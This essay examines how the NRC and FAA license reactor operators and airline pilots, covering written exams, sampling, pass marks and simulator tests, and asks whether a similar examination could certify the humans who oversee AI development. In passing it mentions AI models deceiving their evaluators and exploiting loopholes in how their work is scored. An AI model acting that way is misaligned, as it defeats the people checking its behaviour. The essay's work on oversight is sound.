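# Licensing Examinations for Reactor Operators and Airline Pilots as a Model for Certifying the Overseers of AI Development

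## What a licence certifies, and who oversees AI development

A licensing examination is a test that a person must pass to do a particular job legally. Two of the most demanding systems are those for nuclear power reactor operators and airline pilots. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots. Candidates in both fields take a written test, answer an examiner's questions in person, and show their skill on the equipment or a simulator. They continue to take tests throughout their careers.

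No public body examines the people at AI companies who take charge of training an advanced model or approve its release. For most of the field's history, few people saw a need for such examinations, because the engineers in charge had usually built the systems themselves. AI systems now do much of the building, and it is less clear that the people responsible still know the work first-hand. One response would be to examine them and certify those who pass, as regulators already do with reactor operators and airline pilots. Whether that is a good idea depends a great deal on what the examinations establish in those fields.

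### Machines, organisations and people

Four kinds of approval go by confusingly similar names, and aviation has examples of all of them.

An aircraft has its own certificate, which requires it to conform to an approved design and be in a condition for safe operation. *To Certify or Qualify AI*, a set of slides by Krueger, a US Army helicopter pilot and doctoral student, compares this approval with a pilot's. The aircraft's certificate needs no renewal as long as its owner keeps up the maintenance, but a major alteration requires a new approval. Testers must try the aircraft in every environment where it might operate, on the expectation that its pilots will stay within its performance limits.

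Pilots are harder to assess than aircraft. According to Krueger, nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has "changed", so pilots retake the tests every year and again when they take on a new role. Examiners cannot cover every situation a pilot could meet, so they use a sample of scenarios to test the pilot's judgement and handling of the crew. Krueger calls this qualification, to distinguish it from the certification of aircraft. Approving a person therefore always means inferring from a few hours' performance how they will perform over years of work.

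Organisations can also receive approval. The training rules in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, require every airline to set up a training programme, supply qualified instructors and obtain the FAA's approval before using the programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, a National Nuclear Accrediting Board similarly reviews and accredits nuclear plants' training programmes. The board works under an industry group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the NRC monitors it. Accreditation is evidence that a programme is sound, but it doesn't show whether a particular graduate learned the material.

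The other two approvals attach to a named person. A certificate is a statement by an examining body that the person met a standard. A licence is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids. Either can exist without the other. For example, a professional society may certify members who could legally practise without its certificate. American aviation law calls the pilot's document a "certificate", but it functions as a licence because nobody may captain an airliner without one. The law also uses "certificate holder" for the airline.

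AI developers already do much that resembles the first two sorts of approval. They test models before release and publish policies for managing risk. But the person who signs off a release may understand neither the model nor the policy, even if the model tests well and the policy is good. In his slides, Krueger asks whether an AI system is more like an aircraft, to be certified as a tool, or more like a pilot, to be qualified as a teammate. A certificate for overseers would instead cover the person who answers for the system.

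### How a reactor operator gets a licence

Only people licensed by the NRC may work the controls of an American commercial reactor, with a few exceptions such as trainees supervised by a licence holder. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* in the eCFR defines controls narrowly, as the apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (roughly, how far the chain reaction is from holding steady). The NRC issues one licence for reactor operators, who may work the controls, and another for senior reactor operators, who may also direct the licensed work of others. About 3,600 people hold active licences at power reactors, according to the NRC's *Operator Licensing*.

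A candidate needs several years of related experience, followed by extensive training from the plant's owner in the classroom, on a simulator and on the job. The owner certifies that the candidate has completed the training and is medically fit. The candidate must also have carried out at least five significant control manipulations, on the reactor itself or on a simulator that models it. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes the examination that follows, which consists of a written paper of 75 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test in which candidates walk through the plant and are tested on its simulator. Candidates for the senior licence take a harder operating test and answer 25 further questions, on which they must score at least 70% as well as 80% overall. Examiners and plants use the same manual, the NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination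 Standards for Power Reactors*, which is meant partly to keep the examination consistent between applicants.

Someone who fails may apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one. One of the NRC's four regional offices issues licences to those who pass. A licence is good only for the facility named in the application, and it expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the job. The holder must keep passing the plant's own requalification tests.

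A newer American rule departs from this model. In March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, which *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes as a voluntary alternative route for licensing commercial reactors. The rule includes a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, whose design, as the name implies, is supposed to limit an accident without much help from the crew. Under *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* (eCFR), anyone whose job at such a plant may involve the controls holds a licence automatically, without applying to the NRC. The plant runs the examinations itself under *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (eCFR), using a programme that the NRC must approve in advance, and an NRC representative has the right to attend. The NRC can still suspend an individual. Oversight by a single agency can therefore range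 from examining each person to approving an employer's way of doing so.

### How an airline pilot gets a licence

The FAA requires more of an airline captain than of a first officer. In a rule that took effect in July 2013, the FAA (2013) required a captain to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which is its highest grade of pilot certificate, and to have a type rating for the aircraft and 1,000 hours of airline experience. A type rating is an addition to the certificate that permits a pilot to fly one type of aircraft. CustomsMobile's *§ 121.436*, a 2026 copy of the current regulation, has the same three requirements. First officers also need a type rating, but according to ALPA, the American pilots' union, they may serve with a restricted version of the airline transport certificate.

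The eCFR's *§ 61.153 Eligibility requirements* sets out the stages of airline pilot certification in a fixed order. Most applicants must be at least 23, though one route admits them at 21. They must understand English, be "of good moral character", and already hold a commercial pilot certificate with an instrument rating, or a military or foreign equivalent. An applicant for the usual multi-engine aeroplane certificate must complete an approved training course before the knowledge test and have the required flying experience before the practical test. The eCFR's *Part 61—Certification* defines the practical test as one in which the applicant answers questions and demonstrates manoeuvres, in flight or on a simulator. It defines an examiner broadly, as any person whom the FAA has authorised to give the test. None of the eligibility requirements ties the certificate to an employer, whereas a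 reactor operator who leaves the plant loses the licence.

### The AI development pipeline and its overseers

An AI development pipeline is the process by which a company turns data and computing power into a usable model. Engineers collect and filter large amounts of text, code and images. They then run a training program on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training, using human ratings or tasks that a computer can score, shapes the model to answer questions or work as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself with tools such as a code editor. Evaluators measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour, and then someone decides whether to release it. Software runs every step, and the developers change that software all the time.

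Companies divide the responsibility differently, but four jobs illustrate who the overseers might be. A training-run lead chooses the settings for a run, monitors its measurements and can halt it. A reviewer of AI-written changes reads each proposed change to the software and accepts or rejects it. An evaluation lead decides which tests a model takes and whether a good score is valid, which it may not be if the model has seen the questions before. A release approver, probably a senior manager, decides whether to release the model, based on other people's reports.

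Of these, the training-run lead looks most like a reactor operator, though the resemblance is loose. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control, which acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which works after the event or at the level of policy and mostly detects and corrects failures. An operator at a reactor panel exercises control. A release approver reading an evaluation report is much closer to oversight, and a code reviewer falls somewhere between the two, since a change that the reviewer rejects never takes effect. The existing examinations were developed for people who operate machines, whereas much of an AI overseer's work is reading and deciding whether to believe what they read.

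AI developers have published some information about how much of the pipeline the people who oversee it still know at first hand. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared software, in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had built what it calls an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

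All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The figures also measure who did the work rather than who understands it, and an engineer could in principle read every line that Claude writes. Both companies describe the AI's research as under human supervision or direction, and Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that humans still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The figures are therefore far from enough to show that the overseers no longer understand or control the work.

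They do support a narrower worry. When a colleague writes software, at least one person has thought it through and can explain it to the reviewer. When a model writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to think it through, and may have little time to do so because of the volume. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece of July 2026, goes further and argues that people stay competent to check work by doing that work, which AI is now doing in their place. The argument is about professional work in general, and the piece has no measurements of AI developers' staff. It is still a reason to find out what the staff know, and an examination is one way to do that.

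### The claim to be tested

A certificate for overseers would encourage everyone who relied on it to infer from a pass that the holder understands the pipeline, and then that this understanding is enough to oversee it. Under the NRC's slightly more modest regulation, examinations determine whether a candidate "has learned to operate a facility competently and safely", and those for senior candidates also cover directing others.

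"Well enough" must be defined before anyone can test it. Manheim and Homewood suggest that an overseer must generally understand a system's inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the parts interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change. They treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement. A training-run lead would therefore need to know what data went in and how the software handles it, and be able to distinguish an ordinary fluctuation in the measurements from a sign that the run has gone wrong. A person could know many facts about machine learning and still be unable to make that distinction.

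For the claim to hold, at least seven things have to be true.

1. Someone can write the job down. Examiners need an account of what an overseer must know and do before they can draw questions from it.
2. Examiners can test performance. The candidate has to show the skill on something that behaves enough like the real pipeline.
3. The system stays the same long enough. A pass describes a person's grasp of the pipeline as it stood on the day of the examination.
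4. Competence lasts, or else regular re-examination catches its decline.
5. The examiners are competent and independent. They must know the pipeline well enough to judge the candidate, and they must be free to fail someone whom the developer wants to see pass.
6. A pass predicts good work. People who pass should go on to oversee better than people who fail, and there should be some way of checking that they do.
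7. The holder can act. Someone who spots a fault needs the authority and the time to halt a run, reject a change or hold back a release.

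## Writing the job down: task analysis and the written examination

Without an agreed description of the job, examiners are likely to ask about what they know best or what the training course covered. Content validity is the degree to which an examination samples what the job requires. The NRC works hard to build it into the written examination for reactor operators, and describes its method in enough detail for another field to copy.

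### From 28,000 items to a catalogue

The list began with a job task analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry group behind the training accreditation board. In a job task analysis, analysts break a job into tasks and list the knowledge and skills that each task demands. According to the NRC, the institute identified nearly 800 tasks and more than 28,000 knowledge-and-ability statements (K/As) for reactor operators and senior reactor operators. The list included many elementary or very specific statements because the institute wanted a basis for training programmes at all American plants of the two main reactor types.

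The NRC needed much less. Its examination is meant to protect the public, so the agency kept only the K/As that an operator needs to run the plant safely. It excludes anything that contributes to efficiency but not to safety. One of its examples of a bad question is about when a shift supervisor should inform the shop steward. A supervisor may well need to know that, but it has nothing to do with nuclear safety.

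Licensed operators and NRC examiners then checked the statements for accuracy and completeness, and rated each one's importance to safe operation on a five-point scale. Each statement has one rating for reactor operators and another for senior operators; knowing the process for changing a plant procedure, for example, is rated 3.0 and 3.6. The NRC published the results as catalogues, one for each broad type of reactor. According to its *Task HF3*, a record of the work from the 1980s, the NRC wanted the examination to be a valid measure of the job and its examiners to apply it consistently. The agency had a computerised question bank running by December 1984 and issued a supplement to the first catalogue in April 1987.

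The ratings depend on the raters' judgment. People who already do a job know what it usually demands, but they may underrate knowledge that matters only in an accident none of them has seen. Such a mistake can affect the examination because examiners normally leave out any K/A rated below 2.5, though they may include one if a plant has a good reason.

### Drawing the sample

No written examination can cover the whole catalogue, so the NRC treats the questions as a sample of the K/As, much as a pollster treats respondents as a sample of the public. If the sample is fair, the share of questions a candidate answers correctly estimates the share of the catalogue the candidate knows. The inference fails if someone skews the sample towards easy or familiar topics.

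To prevent that, the agency fixes the number of questions for each part of the catalogue and makes most of the other choices at random. The written examination for the common reactor types has the following structure.

| Part of the catalogue | Questions for all candidates | Extra questions for senior operators |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
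| Generic knowledge, such as radiation control and emergency plans | 6 | 7 |
| Theory of reactors and thermodynamics | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

The NRC added the theory questions in Revision 12 of its manual, which it applied to examinations from 17 March 2022. Before that, candidates took a separate test of fundamentals that was the same for every plant.

Within each part, an examiner can draw the topics with numbered tokens or a random number generator. If a group contains 23 plant systems and the exam needs 26 questions from it, each system gets one question, and the examiner draws three tokens to decide which systems get a second. The examiner then draws a category of knowledge or ability (K/A) for each question, and finally a specific K/A from that category.

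Sometimes the draw produces a K/A that doesn't apply at the plant, or one that nobody can turn into a sound question. The author must record the reason for rejecting it, and the NRC's chief examiner draws a replacement at random. The NRC does not accept a lack of training on the topic as a reason, because the examination should also reveal gaps in the plant's training programme.

Each question has four options and one correct answer. The NRC prefers multiple choice because the score doesn't depend on who marks it, and because short questions let the exam sample more of the material. Reactor operator candidates have six hours, although exam writers aim for a paper that candidates can finish and check in four. Senior candidates answer 25 more questions and have nine hours.

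To pass, a reactor operator candidate must answer 60 of 75 questions correctly, and a senior operator candidate 80 of 100. The senior candidate must also score at least 70% on the 25 extra questions, which means 18 correct answers, because 17 is 68%. A candidate who gets exactly 18 of those needs 62 of the other 75 to pass overall.

### Recall, comprehension and analysis

An exam could sample the catalogue perfectly and still test only memory. The NRC therefore wants exam writers to aim for the deepest level of understanding that suits each K/A. It takes its levels from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of mental skills, and illustrates them with three questions about pump cavitation. Cavitation happens when the pressure at a pump's inlet falls so low that the liquid there boils. The bubbles collapse when they reach higher pressure inside the pump and can damage it.

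For the recall question, candidates choose the correct description of cavitation from four, which requires only remembering the definition. For the comprehension question, they choose what could cause it: colder water at the inlet, a partly closed inlet valve, more back-pressure at the outlet, or more pressure at the inlet. The valve is the right answer because closing it lowers the inlet pressure, so candidates have to connect the definition to how a pump works. In the analysis question, an operator on rounds hears a noise like marbles rattling inside a pump and notices that the discharge pressure is fluctuating. Candidates must diagnose the fault, and the wrong options are other pump faults, such as worn bearings.

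Between 38 and 45 of the 75 reactor operator questions must test comprehension or analysis, as must at least 13 of the 25 senior questions. The NRC mainly argues that operators spend their time diagnosing and predicting, so questions that require diagnosis are closer to the job. It also objects to recall questions on practical grounds, and elsewhere uses the same definition of cavitation as an example of bad writing, because candidates can judge each option true or false without reading the question.

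The level of a question also depends on what the candidate has seen before. Many trainees will have come across the comparison with marbles in a course, so for them the analysis question tests recall. The NRC warns more generally that rehearsed questions test only recognition.

### Why the pass mark stays at 80%

The NRC fixes the pass mark at 80%, even though every plant has its own exam and some exams are bound to be harder than others. Many testing bodies write the questions first and set the pass mark afterwards. Experts estimate how likely a barely qualified candidate is to answer each question correctly, and the sum of their estimates becomes the pass mark. The NRC instead tells exam writers to write an exam on which a barely qualified candidate would score at least 80%. Most questions should be ones that 70% to 90% of candidates would get right.

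The NRC argues that the pass mark is not arbitrary, because the questions reflect their writers' judgement of what a qualified operator should know. It also argues that a fixed mark promotes consistency between plants and helps to maintain public confidence. This defence seems reasonable, but it makes the standard depend heavily on how well question writers judge difficulty. The NRC admits that it has no equivalent of the K/A catalogue for difficulty, and that specialists tend to underestimate how hard their own questions are. It advises question writers to look at past results and to give reviewers' estimates more weight than their own.

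Historically, about 90% of candidates have scored 80% or more. That pass rate could result from good training or from easy exams, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

### What a pass says about a borderline candidate

Even if every question is of the right difficulty, luck plays a part, because a candidate may happen to know more or less of the sample than of the whole catalogue. A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a candidate knows a share p of the catalogue and that each question is an independent random draw from it. The number of correct answers then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of passing the reactor operator paper is the sum, for k from 60 to 75, of

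C(75, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(75 − k),

where C(75, k) is the number of ways of choosing k questions out of 75.

Candidates can also guess. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so someone who knows 70% of the material and guesses on the rest would expect to score 77.5%.

| Share of the catalogue known | Chance of passing without guessing | Chance of passing when guessing the rest |
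|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.5% | 36% |
| 80% | 57% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

The written examination reliably passes people who know 90% of the material and fails those who know 60%, who would pass only 3.5% of the time even if they guessed the answers they didn't know. It is much less reliable for candidates between those levels. A candidate who knows 70% and guesses the rest has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing. If candidates at that level can retake the examination with a new paper two months after failing, their chance of passing within two attempts is 59%, even if they learn nothing in between.

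The NRC has its chief examiner regrade every borderline reactor operator paper, meaning one that scores between 78% and 82% (59, 60 or 61 correct answers). This catches marking errors, but it can't correct for an unlucky selection of questions. For a candidate who knows exactly 80% of the material and never guesses, the standard deviation of the score is about 3.5 questions, or nearly five percentage points. Halving the deviation in percentage points would take a paper four times as long, which would last 24 hours at the present rate.

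The model is crude. The NRC spreads its questions across the catalogue, so luck affects the real sample somewhat less than it would affect independent draws. Real guesses aren't blind either, because partial knowledge helps candidates rule out some options, while a well-written wrong answer attracts people who half-understand the topic. Reactor operators must also pass an operating test.

Most importantly, the number of unqualified people who pass depends on how many of them take the examination. Reactor candidates train for a long time beforehand, and their high pass rate suggests that most of them know well over 80% of the material, provided the examinations are hard enough. If AI developers sent people to a similar examination without similar training, more of the candidates would probably be borderline, and passing would be weaker evidence that a candidate knew the job.

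### The FAA's knowledge test

The FAA also gives airline pilots a written test, but its standard is lower. Applicants for the usual multi-engine certificate have four hours to answer 125 multiple-choice questions with three options each, and the pass mark is 70%. Someone who knew 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70% on average. On the reactor paper, a guesser would need to know about 73% of the answers to average the pass mark. The FAA's counterpart to the K/A catalogues is the Airman Certification Standards, which list what an applicant must know, consider and be able to do in each task.

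For many years the FAA published its test questions, so applicants could memorise them. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests: Learning or Rote Memorization?* (2004), a NASA study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, gave 48 student pilots a mixture of published questions, versions with changed wording, answer order or figures, and new questions on required knowledge that the published set didn't cover. The students did significantly worse on some of the altered and new types than on the originals. The study was small and tested trainees rather than airline pilots, but it suggests that part of a good score came from remembering the questions. The FAA now releases only sample questions, and the NRC limits how many old questions exam writers may reuse.

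### A list for AI overseers

Published accounts of what AI overseers need to know are much less specific than a K/A catalogue. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026), one of the fuller accounts, draws on computer science, psychology, law and other fields, and divides the work into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, overseers need the right information and must notice and correctly interpret the relevant signs in it. To intervene, they need authority, skill, a correct understanding of the situation and the willingness to act. Overseers also increasingly need technical knowledge specific to AI, including how models behave and how they go wrong.

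Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template that organisations can fill in, with a space for overseers' knowledge, skills and abilities. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. All four are uses of AI systems, so the template has not yet been tested on overseeing how a developer builds them. Gaube and colleagues say it is hard to identify the capabilities that overseers need because current systems are complex and opaque and developers release them quickly.

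A typical K/A is far narrower. One requires operators to know what to do if the pressure instrument on the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps a reactor's coolant under pressure, fails and reads too high. An examiner could write a question from that in an afternoon, but one given only "understand model behaviour" would first have to decide what the job was. Manheim and Homewood's requirement that an overseer understand a system's inputs, outputs and components is about as general as "understand model behaviour".

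A proper job analysis could get much closer to the detail of a K/A. One task for a training-run lead might be deciding whether to continue after a sudden jump in the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. The lead would need to know how to check for a corrupted batch, which saved copy of the model to restart from, and whom to tell. A reviewer of AI-written changes would need to know which parts of the software the automatic tests don't cover. Much of this is ordinary engineering, and a competent team could probably write it down in a few months.

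Two steps in the NRC's method would be harder to copy. The nuclear industry had a common body that could pool knowledge from every plant, whereas AI developers compete with each other and treat much of their pipelines as trade secrets. The raters must also agree on what they are trying to prevent. Reactor operators broadly agree that it is core damage and the release of radioactivity. In a group of AI engineers, some might worry most about stolen models, others about models that deceive their evaluators, and others about ordinary software faults. They would rate the same statement very differently, so an average of their ratings wouldn't mean much.

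### Questions without an agreed answer

Examiners with a good list would still have to write questions they could mark. The NRC requires each question to have one correct answer that all qualified graders would agree on. For every question, the author must cite a technical reference and explain why the other options are wrong. Mistakes still get through, and candidates can challenge questions after the exam. If two compatible answers turn out to be correct, the agency accepts both. It deletes the question if the two contradict each other, if three or more answers are correct, or if none is. If the agency deletes seven or more of the 75 questions, officials must check that the rest still cover the job.

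Reactor examiners can usually satisfy this rule because the physics of pumps and chain reactions is well understood and written procedures specify what operators must do. Trained AI models are much less well understood. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a model performs but usually can't explain why it produces a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how far a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer, and about how much good behaviour in tests reveals about behaviour after release. Tools that explain a model's outputs can help, but Gaube and colleagues note that they don't guarantee real understanding.

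The difficulty affects even familiar faults such as contamination, in which a model has already seen the test questions during training. An examiner could write three questions about contamination, modeled on the cavitation ones. A recall question about the definition would be easy to write. In a comprehension question, candidates could pick the likely cause from four events, one of which was the addition of text from a website where people discuss the test.

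The analysis question is harder to write. Suppose a new model scores 20 points more than its predecessor on a public coding test, but no more on newly written tasks of the same kind. The expected answer would be contamination. But the same pattern could arise if the developer had trained the model on exercises in the public test's format, or if the new tasks were harder than their authors thought. A good candidate could defend any of these explanations, so the question would break the NRC's rule. The author could fix this by adding that the model can complete the public test's questions word for word from their opening lines. That would make the answer clear but the question easier, and evaluation leads at work have to think of looking for that clue themselves.

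The four parts of the written reactor examination are a useful guide to what an examination for AI overseers could cover now. Generic procedures would be the easiest part, because a developer's own rules specify who may halt a run, which changes need a second reviewer and how to report an incident. Questions about the pipeline's systems would also have clear answers, because engineers can check where the data come from, which filters they pass through and what happens if a storage system fails.

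Evaluation methods are partly statistical, which helps examiners because statistical questions have known answers. For example, if a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 100 independent trials, a candidate should know that the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of about 3%. A multiple-choice question could detect an evaluation lead who makes the serious mistake of concluding that the behaviour never happens.

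Examiners could write questions about abnormal events from records of past incidents in which engineers found the cause and confirmed it by fixing the fault. These incidents might involve corrupted data, contaminated tests, or a model that found a loophole in how a program scored its work. The exam would then cover only faults that people already understand, so a candidate could pass and still be unprepared for a new kind of failure.

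The theory part would be the weakest. The NRC argues that operators need a solid grasp of fundamentals because procedures don't cover every situation. Its theory questions are based on physics that operators can use to predict how a reactor will respond. Examiners could test overseers on the settled mathematics of how training adjusts a model's internal numbers. But no comparable theory lets an overseer predict whether a particular model will deceive its evaluators or misbehave on an unfamiliar task, so no examiner could write an answer key for those questions today.

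Leaving such topics out would make the exam fairer to mark but less relevant to the job, and the NRC warns that omitting important K/As reduces content validity. The loss would be smaller for a code reviewer, because much of what a reviewer needs to know has answers that someone can check. A release approver spends much more time weighing evidence that experts dispute, so an exam limited to agreed answers might miss the most important part of the work.

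When experts disagree about whether a model is safe, examiners could still ask what a piece of evidence fails to establish. The experts may agree that a certain test result doesn't prove the model safe, and that is enough for an answer key. These questions would suit release approvers particularly well, since reading too much into a good result is probably one of the easiest mistakes for them to make. But approvers who recognise that the evidence is inconclusive still have to decide whether to release the model, and a multiple-choice paper can't test how well they would decide.

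## Testing performance: oral questions, walkthroughs and simulators

A written exam can show that a candidate knows what to do when a pump fails, but not whether they would notice the failure in a control room with hundreds of indicators, find the right procedure and finish the job in time while two colleagues are talking. The licensed crew at Three Mile Island misread their indicators in 1979. The NRC's operating test and the FAA's practical test are meant to cover these skills.

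In the first part of the operating test, candidates work through a series of short tasks alone with an examiner. In the second, they join a crew in a simulator, where the examiners introduce problems.

### Fifteen tasks, one at a time

A job performance measure is a single task that a candidate carries out while an examiner watches. New candidates do 15. A new reactor operator candidate does four administrative tasks, eight on systems worked from the control room, and three out in the plant. A new senior operator candidate does five administrative tasks and ten on systems. In one administrative task, the candidate reads a drawing and works out which valves will close and which alarm will sound after two switches close.

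Whoever writes the task must define the result that counts as success. In one of the NRC's examples, the candidate must open the valves on the main steam lines while the pressure difference is under 200 pounds per square inch, then isolate a steam line break before two areas of the plant get too hot, roughly eight minutes after the alarms. The writer also marks the critical steps, those the candidate must get right to reach that result, and every task needs at least two. A candidate who misses a critical step but then goes back and does it correctly still passes if the slip did not harm the system.

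Candidates may consult the plant's procedures, as operators do at work, but they must know the immediate emergency actions from memory. Out in the plant, they usually describe their actions without touching the equipment. To close a valve, for example, a candidate has to say which way the handwheel turns and how the stem moves. Pointing at the valve and saying that it is closed is not enough. The examiner tells candidates what they would see or hear if they were doing the job, such as a light coming on, and tries not to give hints by tone of voice.

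A reactor operator candidate performs 11 system tasks, and in four to six of them the normal method fails partway through. The candidate might start a pump that trips a minute later, and would have to notice, diagnose the problem and switch to the method that the plant's procedures prescribe for that case. The instructions must not hint at the failure. Since a written alternative always exists, these tasks test whether candidates recognise that they need it, and examiners learn little about how candidates would improvise. Candidates also know from the NRC's public manual that about half of the system tasks will go wrong, so they probably watch more closely than they would on an ordinary night shift.

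Examiners base the oral questions on the tasks. An examiner may ask follow-up questions when a candidate struggles, does something unexpected or makes a remark that suggests a misunderstanding, and must write down both the question and the answer. The questions help the examiner distinguish a candidate who understood the system from one who followed the steps and was lucky. A candidate who completes a task but then shows a severe lack of understanding may still fail it. A candidate who doesn't complete the task can't pass it by answering the questions well.

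To pass this part, a new candidate must complete 12 of the 15 tasks. Reactor operator candidates must also complete at least two of the four administrative tasks, and senior candidates at least three of their five.

### Scenarios and critical tasks

For the simulator test, up to three candidates form a crew and go through two or three scenarios, each lasting an hour to an hour and a half. Each candidate normally has their own examiner. The candidates change seats between scenarios, so every reactor operator candidate spends one scenario at the reactor controls and another looking after the rest of the plant. If the crew is short of people, qualified plant staff fill in. They know the script but may not coach anyone. An instructor plays anyone the crew might telephone.

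A scenario opens with a shift handover that describes the state of the plant, including any equipment out of service. The crew may then begin something routine, such as a change in power, before an instrument fails or a small leak appears. A major event later shuts the reactor down. After the crew starts the emergency procedures, at least one more failure must affect their choices. Losing a safety pump, for example, changes their strategy if it was the only one available, but hardly matters if others are running. Across the scenarios, each reactor operator candidate must deal with at least four failures of instruments or components and two major events.

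The NRC prefers faults that develop gradually, because examiners learn a lot from how a crew responds to a slowly worsening condition. When a pipe bursts, operators can do little at first but watch. Faults that come too quickly hide one another's symptoms, while long gaps between faults make candidates who know that something is about to happen needlessly anxious. Scenario writers may not alter the simulator's physics to make an event worse, and they must write new scenarios or substantially change old ones so that nobody has rehearsed them.

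Each scenario contains at least two critical tasks, which are actions that the crew must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. To qualify, a task needs four things:

- a cue that indicates when to act
- feedback that lets the crew see the effect of acting or failing to act
- a way to succeed in the conditions of that scenario
- a standard that examiners can measure.

The standard is harder to write than it looks. One of the NRC's bad examples tells the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure was zero would still have complied. The author has to add a limit beyond which the action is too late, and the NRC advises authors to ask how a candidate could fail. Good limits include the point at which the plant loses a safety function or the crew would have to switch to a different emergency procedure.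 If the plant's safety analysis assumes operators will act within a certain time, that time can be the limit.

The same rules keep some important things off the list of critical tasks. "Understands the significance of the alarm" can't be a critical task because nobody can observe it. Deciding how serious an emergency is can't be one either, because nothing on the simulator's panels shows the candidate whether the decision was right. The NRC tests that decision in the administrative tasks, where an examiner can mark it against the plant's emergency plan.

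Examiners may also add a critical task after the scenario, and count it as failed, if a candidate's mistake endangers a plant that was under adequate control.

### Grading, and mistakes that a colleague corrects

Examiners sort errors by their consequences. Failing a critical task is a critical error. Significant errors include causing an avoidable automatic shutdown or an unplanned change of more than 10% of full power. The rest are ordinary errors, but even these count only if the candidate fell short of an established standard, such as a plant procedure.

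The examiner then assigns each error to one or two factors, such as operating controls accurately or interpreting alarms. Every factor starts with three points. The examiner deducts one point for an ordinary error, two for a significant error, and all three for a critical error. Deductions for communication errors are smaller, and the first such error on each factor isn't penalized. The examiner multiplies each factor's score by its weight and adds up the results to get a grade out of three for each broad competency. The candidate needs more than 1.8 in every competency, with some leniency for communication.

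A candidate who makes two critical errors fails regardless of the grades. One critical error can also be enough to fail. If it falls on a factor with a weight of 0.4, and the candidate is otherwise perfect, the grade for that competency is 3 − (0.4 × 3) = 1.8, which is just too low to pass.

The strictest rule is that candidates are graded on mistakes their colleagues prevent. If a candidate in the simulator reaches for the wrong switch and a colleague stops them, the NRC tells examiners to work out what would have happened without the colleague and to grade the candidate on that outcome. A candidate who notices a colleague's mistake and says nothing may share the blame, because the examiner may conclude that the candidate agreed with it.

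A mistake should count against a candidate even when a colleague catches it, because the licence belongs to one person, who will work with other crews that may not catch it. The NRC does expect candidates to check each other during the test, as good crews should. It is more forgiving when candidates correct themselves. Senior candidates, for example, may correct some misreadings of the plant's operating limits during the questions afterwards, if the time allowed for acting on those limits has not run out.

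The distinction matters for AI development because many of its checks overlap. Automatic tests, a second reviewer and an AI reviewer may all look at the same change. If the overseer approves a faulty change and an automatic test then blocks it, the system has worked, but the overseer has still missed the fault. An examiner would need to record each person's decision before the other checks return results.

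### The airline pilot's practical test

The pilot's practical test also begins with oral questions. The examiner asks about the aircraft's systems, performance and limits, among other things, and the applicant must pass this part before flying. Airline pilots normally do the flying part in a simulator, where the examiner can safely simulate an engine failure during take-off and can also ask for stalls, instrument approaches and abandoned landings.

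The FAA's Airman Certification Standards set numerical tolerances for many of these manoeuvres. On the final part of a precision instrument approach, for example, an airline transport applicant must stay within five knots of the intended speed and keep the needles that indicate the correct path within a quarter of the distance from the centre to the edge of their scale.

An applicant can drift outside a tolerance and still pass. The examiner fails those who do it consistently or don't promptly correct it, and anyone whose mistake forces the examiner to step in to keep the flight safe. In the reactor test, too, an applicant's error counts even if someone else corrects it.

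The two tests are scored differently. A pilot who fails one area of operation fails the whole test, but can keep credit for the other areas for up to 60 days while retraining. A reactor operator candidate can fail three of the 15 tasks and still pass the walkthrough. Failing an applicant for one weak area makes more sense when any single weakness could be fatal, while the NRC's allowance for some failures makes more sense when the tasks are only a sample of a much longer list.

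### Testing a whole flight

The usual test treats manoeuvres as separate items. The examiner can fail an engine, watch the response, and then reset the simulator for the next exercise. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), a circular on an alternative way for airlines to train and test crews, this leaves out the way most accidents develop. Small errors build up over a flight, unnoticed or uncorrected, until one is fatal.

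The programme came out of a joint government and industry task force that first met in September 1987. The task force recommended, among other things, approving training by its content instead of its hours and requiring training in crew resource management, which means using all the people and resources available to the crew through good communication, judgement and sharing of work. In June 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, recommended exercises that test how well crews coordinate. The FAA issued a special rule in 1990 and made the programme a permanent part of its regulations in 2005. It remains voluntary for airlines.

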